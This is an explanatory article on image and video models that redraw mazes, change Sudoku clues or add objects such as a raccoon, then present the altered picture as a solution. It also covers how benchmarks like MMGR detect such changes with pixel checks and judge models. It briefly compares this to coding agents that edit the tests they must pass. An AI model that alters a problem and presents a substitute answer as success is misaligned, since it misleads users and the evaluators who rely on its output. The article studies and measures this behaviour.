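# Image and Video Models That Change the Problem They Were Given

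## What does it mean for a model to alter the problem it was given?

Image and video models produce pictures or clips from a text instruction, often combined with a picture the user supplies. People use them mostly to make and edit images, but researchers also give them problems whose answer is a picture, such as a route through a maze, a completed Sudoku or a ring around a hidden object. Sometimes the model changes the maze, the digits or the scene, so its picture shows a solution to a different problem.

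An example from April 2026 shows a model altering the problem it was given. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on the 21st, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?*, asked it and several other models for a crowded scene in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books, with a raccoon holding a ham radio (an amateur radio set) somewhere in it. He could find no raccoon in two of the pictures, one from OpenAI's older model and one from the new model at its default settings. A reader on the forum Hacker News then gave one of these pictures back to ChatGPT and asked it to circle the raccoon in red, or to put a cross through the entire image if there was no raccoon. ChatGPT returned the picture with a red circle around a raccoon holding a radio. Willison alternated this result with the original in an animation, which shows that the original has no raccoon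 at that spot. He may have missed a raccoon elsewhere in the crowd, but ChatGPT added the one inside the circle.

### From picture to picture

Willison had already shown the older model's picture to Claude Opus 4.7, a vision-language model from Anthropic that takes images and text as input and returns text. It answered that there was at least one raccoon, very well hidden, but that it could not definitively spot it. Willison attributed this to the instruction card drawn in a corner of the scene, which mentions the raccoon. Whether or not the answer was right, it was only text and left the picture unchanged.

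With an image-editing model the answer and the picture are one object. *What Changed?* (2025), a paper on detecting and judging edits, writes the operation as

e = f(x, t)

where x is the original image, t the written instruction, f the model and e the new image. The model should make the changes that t specifies and preserve the rest of x. But e is a complete new picture. In general the program does not take a pen to x; it computes the whole of e, including the parts nobody asked it to touch, and those parts match the original only as well as the model reproduces them.

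*SpotEdit* (Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of models, which differ in how they produce an image. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. Autoregressive models build the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Hybrids use an autoregressive part to handle the text and a diffusion part to produce the image.

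Image-to-video generation works on the same plan, with many outputs in place of one. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *VIPER*, a set of test problems for video models, write it as

V = {f₁, f₂, …, fₙ} = M(I, p)

where I is the supplied image, p the instruction, M the model and each f a frame of the video V. In tests of Google's Veo 3 by Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, the supplied image served as the first frame and the model continued it for eight seconds at 24 frames a second. That makes 192 frames, and a wall or a digit can come out differently in any of them. Wiedemer and colleagues call problem-solving of this kind "chain-of-frames", after the chain of thought that a language model writes out before its answer.

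In Google's service, a language model rewrites the user's instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the solutions to simple Sudokus probably come from that language model, and they treat the rewriter and the generator as a single system. It makes sense to use "the model" in the same way when discussing altered problems, since a user sees only what the whole service returns.

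### A definition

Call the problem that the user supplies P. It consists of a task and an original, meaning the image or first frame exactly as supplied. Some parts of the original are given elements, which the task requires to stay fixed: the walls of a maze, the printed clues of a Sudoku, the people in a crowd scene. The model returns a picture or video showing a problem P′ together with a purported solution S. The model has altered the problem if

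1. the task required the given elements to stay fixed,
2. those elements differ between P and P′, and
3. the model presents the output as a solution, or an evaluator scores it as one.

In the clearest case, S is valid for P′ but not for P. For example, the reader's red circle correctly answers the crowd scene that ChatGPT returned, but it doesn't answer the one ChatGPT received.

Matchstick puzzles show the same structure with numbers. Suppose a model is given the false equation 6 + 4 = 4, laid out in calculator-style digits, and told to make it true by moving one stick. Moving the middle bar of the 6 to its upper right solves the puzzle, giving 0 + 4 = 4. A picture of 6 + 4 = 10 also shows a true equation, but it contains four more sticks than the original. In *GenPuzzle*, a benchmark of 2,005 picture puzzles, Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) frequently found outputs that showed true equations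 with the wrong number of sticks.

Editing a single object can be enough to turn P into P′ and make a wrong answer right. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes a procedure for making such pairs deliberately. In one example, a picture is paired with the question "What size is the red block?", and the right answer is "small". An image model then enlarges the block until it is about as tall as a large cylinder nearby, leaving everything else unchanged, and the right answer becomes "large". *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions. A model picks a wrong option that one local edit could make true, and an editor makes the edit. The editing step succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 attempted samples. In both procedures the edit is the assigned task, so condition 1 fails and neither counts as altering the problem in the sense used here.

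An output can meet conditions 1 and 2 without being the clearest case. A model might redraw a corner of a maze that the correct route never enters, leaving S valid for both P and P′. Or it might redraw the whole maze and run the path through a wall of the new one, leaving S valid for neither. Any output that meets the first two conditions is an altered input, whether or not S is valid, so a count of changed mazes is a count of altered inputs. Establishing that the model solved a substitute also requires trying S on the original.

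Sometimes the instruction specifies what must stay fixed, but often this is left implicit. For a small Sudoku, Wiedemer and colleagues told Veo 3 to fill only the empty cells and not to change anything else in the picture. Li and colleagues split a task into an explicit target, such as "solve the maze", and implicit constraints, such as not crossing the walls. When a constraint is implicit, it can be unclear whether a model that breaks it has failed to follow the instruction. This is a difficulty for pictures in general, where a changed background may or may not matter. It is much less of a difficulty for puzzles, because "solve this maze" has no definite meaning if the walls may move.

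The picture may have contained no raccoon, in which case the reader had asked for a cross. In about 40 per cent of the 500 test items built by Ghazanfari and colleagues, the instruction names an object that one of the supplied pictures does not contain. They hold that the model should return the input image unchanged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can generate both images and text, seldom did so. When the object was missing from the picture to be edited, a vision-language model used as a classifier found the target object in 81.2 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs for synthetic images and 91.7 per cent for real ones. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, with a filter that accepts an editing instruction only if it passes every check, including one that the object it names exists in the source image. A user who asks where the raccoon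 is cannot run that check first, because whether the picture contains one is part of what they want to find out.

The definition does not refer to intent. Its three conditions can hold whatever the cause, including poor copying of the original or a habit from training. Words such as "cheating" and "hacking" in this literature usually describe a pattern in the output. These models also resemble coding agents that edit the tests they are supposed to pass, but so far only in their results.

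### Three senses of reporting success

Condition 3 is looser than it looks, because "the model reported success" can mean several things. The output may include text saying that the problem is solved. The picture may imply success without a caption, for example with a ring around an animal or an unbroken line from start to finish. Or an evaluator, whether a person or a program, may count the output as a success even though nothing in it states one.

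Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. Showing stated success requires the text that came with the picture. Willison's post reproduces the circled raccoon but no written reply from ChatGPT, so it documents implied success. Video generators return no message apart from any writing inside the frames, so they have no other place to state success. A benchmark that scores their videos can establish what the frames imply and what the scoring rule credits.

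Whether a model's answer counts as a success depends on the scoring rule. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a puzzle made of several coloured grids and told it to complete the lower-right grid without changing the others. They write that, in the output they show, Veo 3 did not follow the prompt perfectly but completed the lower-right grid correctly. An evaluator who checks only that grid will accept the answer, but one who also requires the model to follow the instruction exactly will reject it.

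*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image and video models, separately records whether each maze's layout changed, whether the path crossed a wall and whether it reached the target. It also gives a gated overall score, which is 1 if the layout is intact, no wall is crossed and the target is reached, and 0 otherwise. A path that reaches the target through a redrawn maze therefore gets credit for reaching the target but scores 0 overall. The maze may still look solved to somebody who glances at it, so a low gated score does not mean that users would notice anything wrong.

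### The forms an alteration takes

The most drastic form is redrawing, in which the model replaces much of the original. Cai and colleagues show mazes from Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, and from GPT-4o's image generator that look little like the mazes the models were given, and they describe Sora 2 as solving mazes it generated itself. Redrawing can also be local, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a model that makes a legal move in a board game but also redraws pieces that had no part in the move.

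A model can insert something the original lacked, as with the raccoon, or delete something that was there. Deleting is more useful in a maze, because one gap in the right place turns a dead end into a route. Some of the failed Veo 3 videos that Cai and colleagues examined have missing wall segments or newly opened passages.

Cropping and rotating are odder because they can change the problem while every remaining object looks the same. Cropping a picture of nine birds may leave only seven to count, and a quarter turn changes which object is on the left. Camera movement can do the same in video, and many of the instructions that Wiedemer and colleagues wrote for Veo 3 end by forbidding zooms and pans. They found that the model tended strongly to animate scenes and was prone to unrequested changes such as camera movement.

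A video can also change the problem midway and still end correctly. Li and colleagues give the example of a clip that reaches the right final state, but with an extra book appearing in the frames between. Comparing the original with the last frame would miss the book. They use "outcome-hacking" for a correct ending reached through an invalid process, and "editing leakage" for unnecessary changes to the image, including altered backgrounds, unrelated new objects and violations of the original task conditions.

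### Permitted edits and plain errors

None of these operations is wrong in itself. *What Changed?* sorts the object-level edits that people ask for into additions, removals and modifications, which are much the same things that spoil a puzzle when nobody asked for them. Willison supplies a neat counterpart to his own raccoon. OpenAI has since brought out newer image models, and ChatGPT has a new image editor, which Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) tried in September. Willison gave one of the newer models, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, a line chart and told it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. A raccoon that was not in the original is what he ordered. (Had the model moved one of the lines on the chart, that would have been another matter.)

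Not every change in pixels alters the problem. Solving a Sudoku requires filling in its blank cells. A video service may also resize the frame, which shifts every wall of a maze slightly but leaves the maze the same. Cai and colleagues found this in a Veo 3 video that met all their requirements.

In a plain error, by contrast, P′ is the same as P, but S is wrong. Examples include a path drawn through an intact wall and an illegal chess move on a faithfully copied board. The open video model Wan 2.2 mostly left the mazes of Cai and colleagues unchanged and drew its paths through the walls. A viewer can recognize this failure from the output alone, because both the wall and the line crossing it are visible. After an alteration, the picture may be consistent, so a viewer would have to compare it with the original to detect the change.

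A bad path is harder to tell from a changed maze when the line crosses a wall and covers part of it. A program that compares wall regions may then register both a crossing and a changed layout. Cai and colleagues found that the two usually occur together in Veo 3's videos, and they interpret most of the layout changes as side effects of the crossings. If they are right, many of those outputs are bad paths through the original maze that a strict comparison also counts as changed mazes.

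## How can an output be checked against the untouched original?

An evaluator compares the output with the original to see whether any given elements have changed, then tests the answer on the original to see whether it solves the problem the user set. For mazes, Sudokus and other puzzles with exact rules, an ordinary program can do both. This is a deterministic check, since the program always gives the same verdict on the same output. When nobody can write such a program, benchmarks usually use a judge model, a vision-language model that scores another model's output.

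### The procedure

The evaluator first stores the original where the model cannot write to it. A video's first frame is supposed to show the supplied image, but the model may have changed it. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model preserves a maze by comparing later frames with the first, so a model that redraws the maze in the first frame and then keeps it still would get full marks. For puzzles, the evaluator should also store the contents in a form that a program can read, such as a list of walls or the digit in each cell. Zhao and colleagues keep such data for GenPuzzle and give the model only the picture and the instruction.

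Next, the evaluator lines the output up with the original, because many systems resize a picture or add borders to it. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested Wan 2.2 on mazes with black borders added, in frames of 832 by 480 pixels. A square maze as tall as the frame starts 176 pixels from the left edge, so a program that expected it at the edge would look for every wall in the wrong place. The alignment should only shift and scale the picture as a whole. A method that can stretch different parts by different amounts may push a moved wall back to where it was, hiding the change the check is meant to find. If part of the original is missing from the output, the evaluator should record a crop and not stretch the rest.

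The evaluator then marks where changes are allowed, such as the blank cells of a Sudoku or the corridors of a maze. The marking has to come from the task and the original, because a region based on differences found in the output would excuse all of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *DiffSpot*, where they made pairs of web-page screenshots by changing one style property of one element, such as its font size. They took the element's position from the page itself and kept a pair only if some pixels inside the element's box had changed and none outside it had.

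A browser can meet that standard because it draws the same page in the same way each time. An image model copies less exactly, so comparing the rest of the picture requires a tolerance. (Pasting the original back over everything outside the allowed region would remove the differences, but that repairs an output and doesn't check it.) Wan and colleagues count a pixel as changed only if it differs by more than a set threshold. Their score, which they call Maze Fidelity, is

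MF = (1/M) Σ (1 − cᵢ/Nᵢ)

where M is the number of frames sampled, Nᵢ the number of background pixels compared in frame i, and cᵢ the number of those that changed. Because this is an average, it hardly registers a short disturbance. Suppose that 30 per cent of the background changes for half a second of an eight-second video, which is 12 frames out of 192. The average is 1 − (12/192) × 0.3, or about 0.98, although the worst frames score 0.70. An evaluator who wants to know whether the maze ever changed should look at the worst frame.

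Finally, the evaluator extracts the answer from the output and checks it against the stored original. *Video Models Reason Early* describes how to do this for a game in which an elf must reach a gift without stepping on any squares of frozen lake. A tracking model follows the elf through the video and gives the centre of its outline in each frame. If the board's left edge is at x₀ and each cell is w pixels wide, an elf centred at x is in column ⌊(x − x₀)/w⌋, counting from zero. The row is calculated the same way. This produces a list of cells, which a program checks against the known map. Any route that ends at the gift and contains no lake squares is accepted.

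Since the map comes from the stored maze, a lake still counts as a lake after the model has painted over it. But the published criteria don't require each cell to be next to the previous one, so an elf that vanished on one side of a lake and reappeared on the other would pass. A careful program would add that condition and, for mazes with thin walls, look up whether a wall separates the two cells.

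The same step works for pictures without a grid. In the raccoon picture, the answer is the position of the red circle, and a reader can check it by looking at that position in the original, as Willison's animation allows.

### The maze check in MMGR

Cai and colleagues built their maze program from standard image processing. Their mazes have black walls and white corridors, with a green square at the start and a red one at the target. An image model draws its route in blue, and a video model has to move the green square along the route. The program identifies each part by colour and takes four measurements. For the layout, it computes the IoU (intersection over union) of the walls, the number of pixels that are wall in both pictures divided by the number that are wall in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the walls are identical.

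| Measurement | What the program compares | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Walls in the output and in the reference maze | IoU above 0.8; for a video, in every frame |
| Wall crossing | The path and the walls | No crossing; for a video, a crossing ratio of no more than 5% |
| Target achievement | The path and the correct route | More than 0.95 of the route covered |
| Detours | The path and the length of the correct route | No loops, and at most 1.3 times the length |

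"Target achievement" requires the path to cover the correct route, not just reach the red square. Each maze has only one solution, so a path that reaches the square another way must have gone through a wall or used an opening that the original lacks.

For a video, the program checks every frame (192 for Veo 3, 360 for Sora 2 and 120 for Wan 2.2) and keeps the lowest wall IoU, so a maze that dissolves and then re-forms will fail. It also joins the green square's positions into one path and compares that path with a picture of the correct solution, because the video's own frames might contain a different maze.

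The program gets the gated score by multiplying four yes-or-no results:

G = L × W × T × D

Each letter is 1 if the output meets the requirement for layout (L), walls (W), target (T) or detours (D), and 0 if it doesn't. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores videos more leniently. It multiplies a score for reaching the goal by the average score on a checklist, where a rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1). A video that reaches the goal and breaks one of five rules once would score 0.9. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but 0.9 is a high score if the broken rule is the one against changing the maze.

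One of Cai and colleagues' own examples, the Veo 3 video that the service had resized, only just passes. Its wall IoU was 0.80, its crossing ratio was 0.005, and its path covered the whole route but was 1.17 times as long. The program also counted 13 loops in the path, though under the published thresholds a single loop should have failed the video. The detour rule as applied must be looser than the published one, so anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need the code.

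### Where wall overlap goes wrong

A high IoU doesn't show that the model left the maze unchanged. If the walls occupy 1,000 pixels and the model deletes 10 of them but changes nothing else, the IoU is 990/1,000 = 0.99. In a wall two pixels thick, those 10 pixels can make a gap five pixels wide, which may open a shortcut to the target. The maze would still pass with 199 pixels deleted, at an IoU of 0.801.

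A low IoU can be just as misleading. Take a straight upright wall 4 pixels thick and move the whole picture one pixel sideways. Across the wall's width, its old and new positions share 3 pixels and together cover 5, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6 although nothing in the maze has changed. For a wall of thickness w and a shift of s, the formula is

IoU = (w − s)/(w + s)

and this exceeds 0.8 only if the wall is more than nine times as thick as the shift. Walls running in the direction of the shift lose very little overlap, so the figure for a whole maze would be somewhere in between. No choice of threshold fixes both problems, since a stricter one rejects more shifted mazes and a looser one accepts more gaps.

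The program should align the output with the original maze, then test the path against the original walls. If the path goes through a gap that appears only in the output, it crosses pixels that are wall in the original, and the program detects the crossing. Alignment removes the one-pixel shift, so a path that stayed in the corridors is not mistaken for one that crosses a wall.

However, if MMGR's crossing ratio is the share of the path that lies on walls, the 5 per cent limit would let a 1,000-pixel path spend 50 pixels on walls, enough to cut through a dozen walls 4 pixels thick. The requirement to cover 95 per cent of the correct route rules out most of these shortcuts, because a useful one usually skips more than 5 per cent of the route. A maze with several valid routes would have no single route to cover, so the program would have to check every crossing separately.

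### Reading a Sudoku back

Cai and colleagues check Sudokus with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads characters in images. The program cleans up the picture, cuts it into equal cells and reads each cell separately, discarding anything that isn't a digit from 1 to 9. It then compares the resulting grid with the original puzzle to see whether any clue has changed, with the rules to see whether a digit repeats in a row, column or box, and with the known solution to count how many blank cells the model filled correctly. The gated score is 1 only if no clue has changed, no digit repeats and every blank is filled correctly.

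A small example shows why the output must be compared with the puzzle. Here is a 4×4 Sudoku with five clues, next to its solution and a possible output.

| Row | Original | Solution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 _ _ | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
| 2 | _ 4 _ _ | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 2 1 |
| 3 | _ _ _ 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 4 | _ _ 2 _ | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 1 2 |

The output satisfies all 12 rules, one for each of the four rows, four columns and four 2×2 boxes. But it changed three of the five clues: the 1 and the 2 in the first row, and the 2 in the last row. It is the correct solution with every 1 and 2 swapped. Swapping two digits throughout a finished Sudoku always gives another valid Sudoku, so checking the rules alone can never detect this. A program that checked only the rules would accept any of the 288 valid 4×4 grids as the answer to this puzzle.

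An evaluator can check the answer by copying the output's other 11 digits into the blanks of the original. The last row then becomes 4 3 2 2, and 5 of the 12 rules fail, so the answer is clearly wrong. MMGR's program would report a changed clue, no repeated digits in the output, and 6 of 11 blanks filled correctly, and it would give an overall score of 0.

In a video, the program reads the grid in every frame and records a changed clue if any frame contains one. It checks the rules and the blanks only in the last frame. This works if every reading is correct, but a single misread clue can fail a flawless video. Five clues in 192 frames require 960 readings. If the software got 99.9 per cent of readings right and its errors were independent, it would read all 960 correctly only about 38 per cent of the time, so most flawless videos would fail. Real errors tend to cluster in blurred frames,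 so this is only an illustration. An evaluator could guard against such false failures by counting a change only if it lasts for several frames. Misreadings probably don't explain MMGR's results, because the changes in Veo 3's 4×4 videos affected 34.5 frames on average.

### Counting matchsticks

In a matchstick puzzle, the number of sticks is given and must stay the same. In calculator-style digits, a 6 takes six sticks and a 4 takes four, while a plus sign and an equals sign take two each. The puzzle 6 + 4 = 4 therefore contains 6 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 18 sticks, as does its solution, 0 + 4 = 4. Counting the sticks is enough to reject 6 + 4 = 10, which has 22.

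Counting the sticks is necessary but not sufficient. The true equation 9 − 5 = 4 also has 18 sticks, but reaching it from 6 + 4 = 4 takes three moves, and the puzzle allows only one. To detect this, a program needs the position of each stick. *MathSticks* (2025), a set of matchstick puzzles for vision-language models, gives every possible stick position its own index. Under such a scheme, an equation is a set of occupied positions. If A is the set in the original and B the set in the output, the model has moved exactly k sticks when k positions are in A but not in B, and k are in B but not in A. For the proper solution, k is 1.

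Zhao and colleagues give full credit only when the equation is true, the symbols are legible, the number of sticks is unchanged and the number of moves is right. However, they leave the decision to a judge model and send hard-to-read outputs to a person.

Counts of other objects have the same weakness. *ABACUS* (2026) tests whether image editors can add, remove or change a stated number of objects and leave the rest of the scene alone. If the task is to change two horses into zebras, a model could delete two horses and paint two zebras elsewhere, and the totals would still be right. The benchmark's program therefore also matches objects by position.

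### How far judge models can replace these checks

For the many tasks that have no exact check, Cai and colleagues used Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Three graduate students then labelled samples of the outputs, at least two of them reviewing each one, and the benchmark reports how often the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs. ARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require the model to infer a rule from examples. The navigation tasks ask for a route through a building, and one of them, SLAG, combines a 3D view with a floor plan.

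| Task | Checker | Veo 3 | Sora 2 | Wan 2.2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Pixel program | 95.56% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Sudoku | Digit reading | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| ARC | Judge model | 94.90% | – | – | – |
| Physics | Judge model | 65.31% | – | – | – |
| SLAG | Judge model | 88.45% | – | – | 62.39% |
| Top-down navigation | Judge model | 79.15% | – | – | 51.69% |
| 3D navigation | Judge model | 75.33% | – | – | 21.67% |
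| Last-mile navigation | Judge model | 53.50% | – | – | 30.00% |

If these figures measure agreement on a pass-or-fail verdict, the lowest are worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. For 3D navigation by Nano Banana Pro, an image generator from Google, reversing all the judge's verdicts would have raised agreement from 21.67 to 78.33 per cent. The judge gave the model a score of 85 per cent on this task. If it passed the same share of the sample that people labelled, those people must have passed only between 7 and 37 per cent of that sample.

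The judge was also lenient on mazes. It gave Veo 3 overall scores of 38.72 to 51.50 per cent on sets of mazes where the pixel program gave 0 to 11.50 per cent. The paper's main text says the headline maze results came from the program, but the appendix says they came from the judge. The main text is correct, because Veo 3's headline score of 3.67 per cent is the average of its six pixel-based scores, which are 10.50 and 11.50 on the two easy sets and 0 on the other four.

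High agreement figures also need care, because when nearly all outputs fail, almost any check will agree with people. If people pass 4 videos out of 100, a program that always answers "fail" agrees with them 96 per cent of the time. MMGR's digit-reading program failed every Sudoku video from all three models. If the 100 per cent agreement refers to overall verdicts, people must also have failed every video they looked at. The agreement would then show that the program did not pass bad videos, but not whether it would wrongly fail a good one, because there were no good videos to test it on. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of imbalance can inflate their figures. The better argument for the deterministic checks is that anyone can inspect the wall mask or the digits behind a verdict and see whether it is right.

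Some statistics do account for imbalance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "fail". The program that always prints "fail" gets a kappa of 0. It also helps to report recall, the share of real violations that a judge finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

*Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recall and precision for much newer judges. The videos came from models that respond to movement commands, and a video counted as a violation if the camera went through an obstacle or the obstacle vanished as the camera approached. People found violations in 44 of 269 videos. Claude Opus 5.5 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.78, which works out to 40 violations found and 11 false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had lower recall (0.81) but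 higher precision (0.92). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, had a recall of only 0.55. It still agreed with people on about 89 per cent of the videos, because most had no violation and a judge that never reported one would agree on 84 per cent.

So the best judges of late 2026 are far better than MMGR's results suggest, at least for walls in fairly natural scenes. But 4 missed violations in 44 is still a lot for certifying that nothing has changed. When Dai and colleagues had a scene's true geometry, they reconstructed the camera's path from the video and laid it over the real map.

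Zhao and colleagues tested three models as judges of picture puzzles by comparing their scores with human scores. They compared 36 average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, one for each of three image generators on each of 12 kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 5.68 points on average, GPT-5.5 by 9.37 and Qwen3-VL by 23.55. All three scored the outputs too high overall, Qwen3-VL by almost 19 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the generators in the same order as people did, and because it overrated each of them by about 3 points, the gaps between them hardly changed.

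This supports using the best of the three to rank models. It is weaker evidence about individual pictures, because a judge that wrongly passes one maze and wrongly fails another can still get the average right. An error of 5.68 points would also matter a great deal on the matchstick puzzles, where the best model scored 10.67. Zhao and colleagues say judges may misread thin paths and small symbols, and they don't claim every score is reliable.

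### Small changes and brief ones

Vision-language models used as judges have trouble with the fine detail that shows whether a maze has changed. *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a benchmark for video models, found that they often struggle with small cells and thin boundaries, and many of its tasks use a program to compare masks or grid cells. Judges can miss changes even when they are given both pictures. Zhang and colleagues showed 13 models the before and after screenshots from DiffSpot. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could name only 40.7 per cent of the changes, though it was right about 98.4 per cent of the unchanged pairs. Zhao and colleagues chose the same model as their judge. DiffSpot tests web pages rather than mazes, and these models date from the spring of 2026 or before, but a judge with this pattern of errors will tend to report that an altered picture is intact. *ABACUS* also found that a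 single judge's object counts diverged from human counts as the scenes got harder.

Video is harder to check because a judge normally isn't given every frame. Cai and colleagues found that their judge became unreliable on hard mazes, where the marker moves fast and a wall may open or a crossing may occur within a single frame. He and colleagues' judge starts by sampling four frames a second. In a video with 24 frames a second, that is one frame in six, so a gap that is open for three frames has an even chance of being missed. The judge then samples at eight frames a second, which would be certain to catch the gap, but only in stretches that it flagged as suspicious in the first pass.

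The second look helps somewhat. In He and colleagues' tests, their evaluator preferred the same video of a pair as people did 73.2 per cent of the time with the closer sampling and 69.5 per cent without it. The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5-mini lowered agreement to 64.3 per cent, and using Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered it to 47.9 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

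Asking a model to draw its route can make its answer easier or harder to judge. Nano Banana, an earlier Google image model, draws its path as a fixed blue line, which a judge can compare with the walls at a glance. When Cai and colleagues asked Veo 3 to draw its route as well, it often drew blue curves through places the green square had never been, which confused the judge. An evaluator should therefore take the answer from the square's movement.

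Some benchmarks choose tasks that can be scored without a judge. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) scores 100 kinds of video task by fixed rules, which is possible because its scenes are simple drawings and most of the tasks have one correct answer. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same for image models, to keep a judge's biases out of the scores. In one of its tasks, the model has to colour an object green and leave the background unchanged. A program extracts the green region and computes its IoU with the correct one. This tests the answer well, but the score might miss background changes that aren't green, so detecting them would need a separate comparison of the rest of the picture with the original.

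Running a judge twice does not replace comparing the output with the original. In *OPIS* (2026), a benchmark for how well video models keep track of objects, the judge gave the same label both times for 181 of 200 claims. This agreement measures the judge's consistency, but a judge that overlooks a missing wall may well overlook it again.

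## How often do models redraw a maze instead of solving it?

How often models redraw a maze depends on both the model and the method used to check for changes. The most detailed count comes from the maze task in MMGR, a benchmark that uses two checks. Both showed that GPT-4o's image generator changed most of its mazes, but for several other models, one check detected changes in hardly any mazes and the other in nearly all of them.

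Cai and colleagues generated 240 mazes, from 3×3 to 13×13 cells. Half came from depth-first search, which tunnels at random and backs up when it gets stuck, and half from Wilson's algorithm, which builds a maze out of random walks. Each half has 40 easy mazes (up to 5×5), 40 medium ones (6×6 to 9×9) and 40 hard ones (10×10 and up). They tested three video models and five image models from 2025 on these mazes, with no training on the task.

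Each model was supposed to generate five outputs per maze, or 200 for each set of 40 mazes, but some seem to have generated fewer. Every published maze rate for Sora 2, GPT-4o and Nano Banana Pro is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, as it would be with one output per maze. If so, a rate of 5 per cent for these models means two outputs out of 40.

The table gives the share of outputs in the depth-first half that have a changed maze. The pixel program counts a maze as changed when its wall IoU is 0.8 or lower.

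| Model | Judge: easy / medium / hard | Pixels: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% / 72.5% / 62.5% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Sora 2 | 67.5% / 47.5% / 57.5% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Veo 3 | 15.5% / 0.5% / 0% | 71% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 5% / 2.5% / 7.5% | 60% / 82.5% / 98.3% |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 3.3% / 0.8% / 2.5% | 96.7% / 47.5% / 1.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | 35% / 10.8% / 6.7% | 2.5% / 7.5% / 0% |
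| Nano Banana | 5% / 0.6% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% / 15% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5% / 0% / 0% | 7.5% / 0% / 0% |

The results for the Wilson mazes were similar. Across all six sets, the judge's rates ranged from 60 to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and from 45 to 67.5 per cent for Sora 2, while the pixel program gave 100 per cent for both models in every set.

### GPT-4o and Sora 2

GPT-4o comes closest to solving a substitute maze. The judge found a continuous path from start to target in 72.5 to 90 per cent of its pictures, depending on the set. In every set, this rate and the rate of changed mazes add up to more than 100 per cent, so some pictures must have had both. On the easy Wilson mazes, 82.5 per cent of the pictures showed a changed maze and 90 per cent had a path to the target, so at least 72.5 per cent had both. By the judge's account, an average of at least 54.6 per cent of pictures had both across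 the six sets.

According to the pixel program, GPT-4o covered the original maze's correct route in none of the pictures in five sets and in 10 per cent of those in the sixth, which is what one would expect if its paths belonged to other mazes.

GPT-4o's walls had a mean IoU of 0.32 with the originals. For comparison, take two unrelated pictures in which walls fill a fraction f of the area, scattered at random. Their expected overlap is about f² and their union 2f − f², which gives

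IoU ≈ f/(2 − f)

or one third when walls fill half of each picture. By this rough standard, GPT-4o kept about as much of the maze as an unrelated maze would have shared with it by chance.

Sora 2's mean was lower still, at 0.13. That figure uses the worst frame of each video, so it may reflect a moment when the walls had faded or moved out of place. But the examples from Cai and colleagues show that redrawing did occur.

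It is less clear that Sora 2 solved the mazes it drew. According to the judge, it reached the target in only 10 to 25 per cent of videos. Some of those videos also passed the judge's overall test, which requires an unchanged maze, so at most 15 per cent of the videos in any set could show Sora 2 both changing the maze and reaching the target.

Sora 2 often replaced the maze it was given, but the evidence that it solved the replacement is weak. Cai and colleagues claim that it did, based on pixel scores for target achievement of 45 to 65 per cent. Those scores measure how much of the original maze's route Sora 2 covered, so they can't show that it solved a different maze. They also carry no penalty for covering anything outside that route. In tests by Wan and colleagues, Sora 2's successful paths through regular mazes were on average about four times as long as the shortest path, and a marker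 that wanders that much will pass over a good deal of any route.

### Models that keep the maze and fail anyway

Models that rarely changed the maze still made errors on the original problem and produced few correct solutions. According to the pixel program, Wan 2.2 changed no more than 10 per cent of mazes in any set, but it crossed walls in 82.5 to 100 per cent of its videos and solved none of the mazes. GPT-image-1.5 changed at most 1.7 per cent of the hard mazes but crossed walls in 90 per cent of the hard depth-first mazes and 97.5 per cent of the hard Wilson mazes.

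Nano Banana Pro did best. It changed 0 to 7.5 per cent of mazes and crossed walls in 30 to 82.5 per cent. It met every requirement in 30 per cent of its pictures for the medium depth-first mazes, but solved none of the hard ones.

Wan 2.2 is also the only model for which the judge flagged far more mazes as changed than the pixel program did. The judge flagged 35 per cent of the easy depth-first mazes, compared with the program's 2.5 per cent. Either could be right, since the judge may have misclassified a path drawn over a wall as a missing wall, or it may have detected small gaps that left the IoU above 0.8.

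### Which evaluator to believe

Which model scores higher depends on the evaluator. Averaged over the six sets, Veo 3's overall score was 45.3 per cent from the judge and 3.67 per cent from the pixel program, while Nano Banana Pro's was 7.5 per cent from the judge and 9.17 per cent from the pixel program. The benchmark's headline maze scores match the pixel averages for every model.

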